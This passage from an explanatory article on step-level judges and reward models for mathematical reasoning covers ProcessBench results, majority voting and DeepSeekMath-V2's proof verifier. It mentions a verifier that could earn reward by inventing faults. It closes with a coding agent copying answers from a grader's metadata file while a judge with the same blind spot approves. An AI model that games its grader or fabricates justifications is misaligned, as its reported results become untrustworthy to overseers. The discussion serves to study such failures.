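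Results from Rahman and colleagues suggest that withholding the outcome from the model that judges the steps can be an advantage. Their scorer, trained on the majority vote of 16 checks by a 32-billion-parameter model, reached an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench. When the model instead saw the correct answer and checked each solution once, the F1 was 66.4. They explain that seeing the answer biased the model's judgments, so it approved flawed steps that led to the right result and rejected sound steps in failed solutions. The gap is small, and the two methods also differed in the number of checks. On 788 steps that the team labeled by hand, the majority vote matched the human labels 89% of the time and a single check matched them 76% of the time.

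In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with a scorer that explained each of its judgments reached 47.4% average accuracy, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained with verified answers. A scorer that gave verdicts without explanations produced 44.1%, even though that scorer had done slightly better on ProcessBench. With both scorers, the reward was the final verdict on the whole solution. The gain therefore supports using a judge that reads the steps more than it supports rewarding each step separately.

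### Training the judge, and the errors it shares with the policy

Developers can also add expert knowledge to a model judge. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek had mathematicians score written proofs and trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' score. A verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing its faults, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real. The verifier's scores were then used to train a model that writes proofs. This verifier scores whole proofs, but it can reject one that reaches a true conclusion by bad reasoning. Expert scores are expensive, and in later rounds DeepSeek replaced them with the combined results of many automatic checks.

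Taking a majority vote over repeated readings makes a judge more likely to detect faults that it usually catches and less likely to detect those that it usually misses. If a judge detects a fault in 60% of independent readings, a majority of 16 readings will detect it about 72% of the time, but if the judge detects it in only 40% of readings, that falls to about 14%.

Faults that a judge usually misses are especially harmful if the policy also tends to produce them, which is more likely when the two models learned from similar data. Rahman and colleagues tested an extreme case, using the same 14-billion-parameter model to write the training solutions, judge them and initialise the scorer. Voting raised the scorer's F1 from 61.8 to 65.1, so a model can evidently recognise many errors of the kind it makes. But an average over ordinary errors doesn't measure how well the judge will detect the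 ones that reinforcement learning selects. If a judge and a coding agent both treat a metadata file meant for the grader as a legitimate input, the judge will approve of copying the answers from it, however many times it reads the transcript.
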